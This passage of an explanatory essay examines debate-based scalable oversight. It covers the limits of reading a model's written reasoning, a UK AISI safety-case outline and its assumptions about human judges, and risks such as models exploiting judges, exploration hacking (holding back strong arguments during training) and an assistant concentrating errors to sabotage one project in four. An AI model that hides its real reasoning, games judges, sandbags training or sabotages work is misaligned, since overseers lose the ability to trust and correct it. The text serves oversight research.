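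For the same reason, a valid proof in Lean is valid whatever led the model to it, but it shows little about the model's aims. In the DeepMind study, the solver and critic reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote for it. The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so the solver could reach a right answer through faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward. Training a model to write for a checker may make its explanations differ more from its actual reasoning, because it rewards explanations the checker can follow, whether or not they describe how the model found the answer.

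People can try to learn a model's real reasons by reading the reasoning it writes down while it works. This succeeds only if the model reasons in writing and the written version is accurate. A model that can solve a problem without writing leaves nothing to read, and one that can control what it writes may leave out the real reason.

In a debate between two copies of a model, one copy might correctly argue that the other concealed the real reason for its answer. But if the judge can't see the reasoning behind the answer, the judge can't check the accusation. Debate works best for claims about the world that the judge can trace to an accessible fact, and claims about a model's reasons may not be traceable to one.

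### What a safety case needs from human judges

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's 2025 outline of one covers a research assistant that works inside an offline data centre and was trained through debate, such as prover-estimator debate. The argument depends on four claims: training found strategies close to the best possible, those strategies give correct answers in all but a small share of cases, continued training keeps the share of wrong answers from growing, and the remaining mistakes are too few to cause serious harm.

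Human judges matter most for the second part. They can't rule on every debate during training, so a model has to imitate their verdicts. The table lists what the argument assumes about the human judges.

| Assumption | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes cancel out | Good, if the mistakes are independent and there are enough verdicts |
| Systematic mistakes are small | Weak: Liu and colleagues found that style sways people, and nobody knows how small is small enough |
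| A model can imitate people's verdicts faithfully | Mostly untested; models have learned to exploit the AI judges in training studies |
| Rulings on small steps lead to the truth | Partial: proofs cover idealised cases, but words can change meaning between steps and some knowledge has no explicit argument |
| Slightly wrong verdicts don't change the conclusion | Unknown for most real questions |

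Random mistakes can still do harm when the judge has a blind spot. In the example at the start, the bad argument overtook the right answers only because the judge randomly rejected one right answer in ten. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that a method can correct for random mistakes by sampling enough verdicts, but must also stay safe when people are systematically wrong.

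UK AISI proposes trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare people's verdicts with the truth. People may make different mistakes in subjects where researchers can't check the answers, and researchers may not think to look for every bias. UK AISI's outline therefore excludes questions about values and suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. UK AISI expects good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

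The case also fails if a model holds back during training. A debater might avoid a strong argument so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. One possible test is to train the critic further against an opponent that no longer changes. If the opponent's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that the models were not holding back. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule this out and considers it a major gap.

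Because some mistakes will remain, the outline also depends on limiting what the assistant can do. Suppose sabotaging a research project takes 20 bad actions, and the assistant takes 500 actions per project with an average error rate of 1%, or five mistakes per project. It could still sabotage one project in four by making 20 mistakes in that project and none in the other three. The outline tries to prevent mistakes from adding up by resetting the data centre between projects and checking each final paper through repeated debates. It does not cover uses in which a few mistakes could be disastrous.
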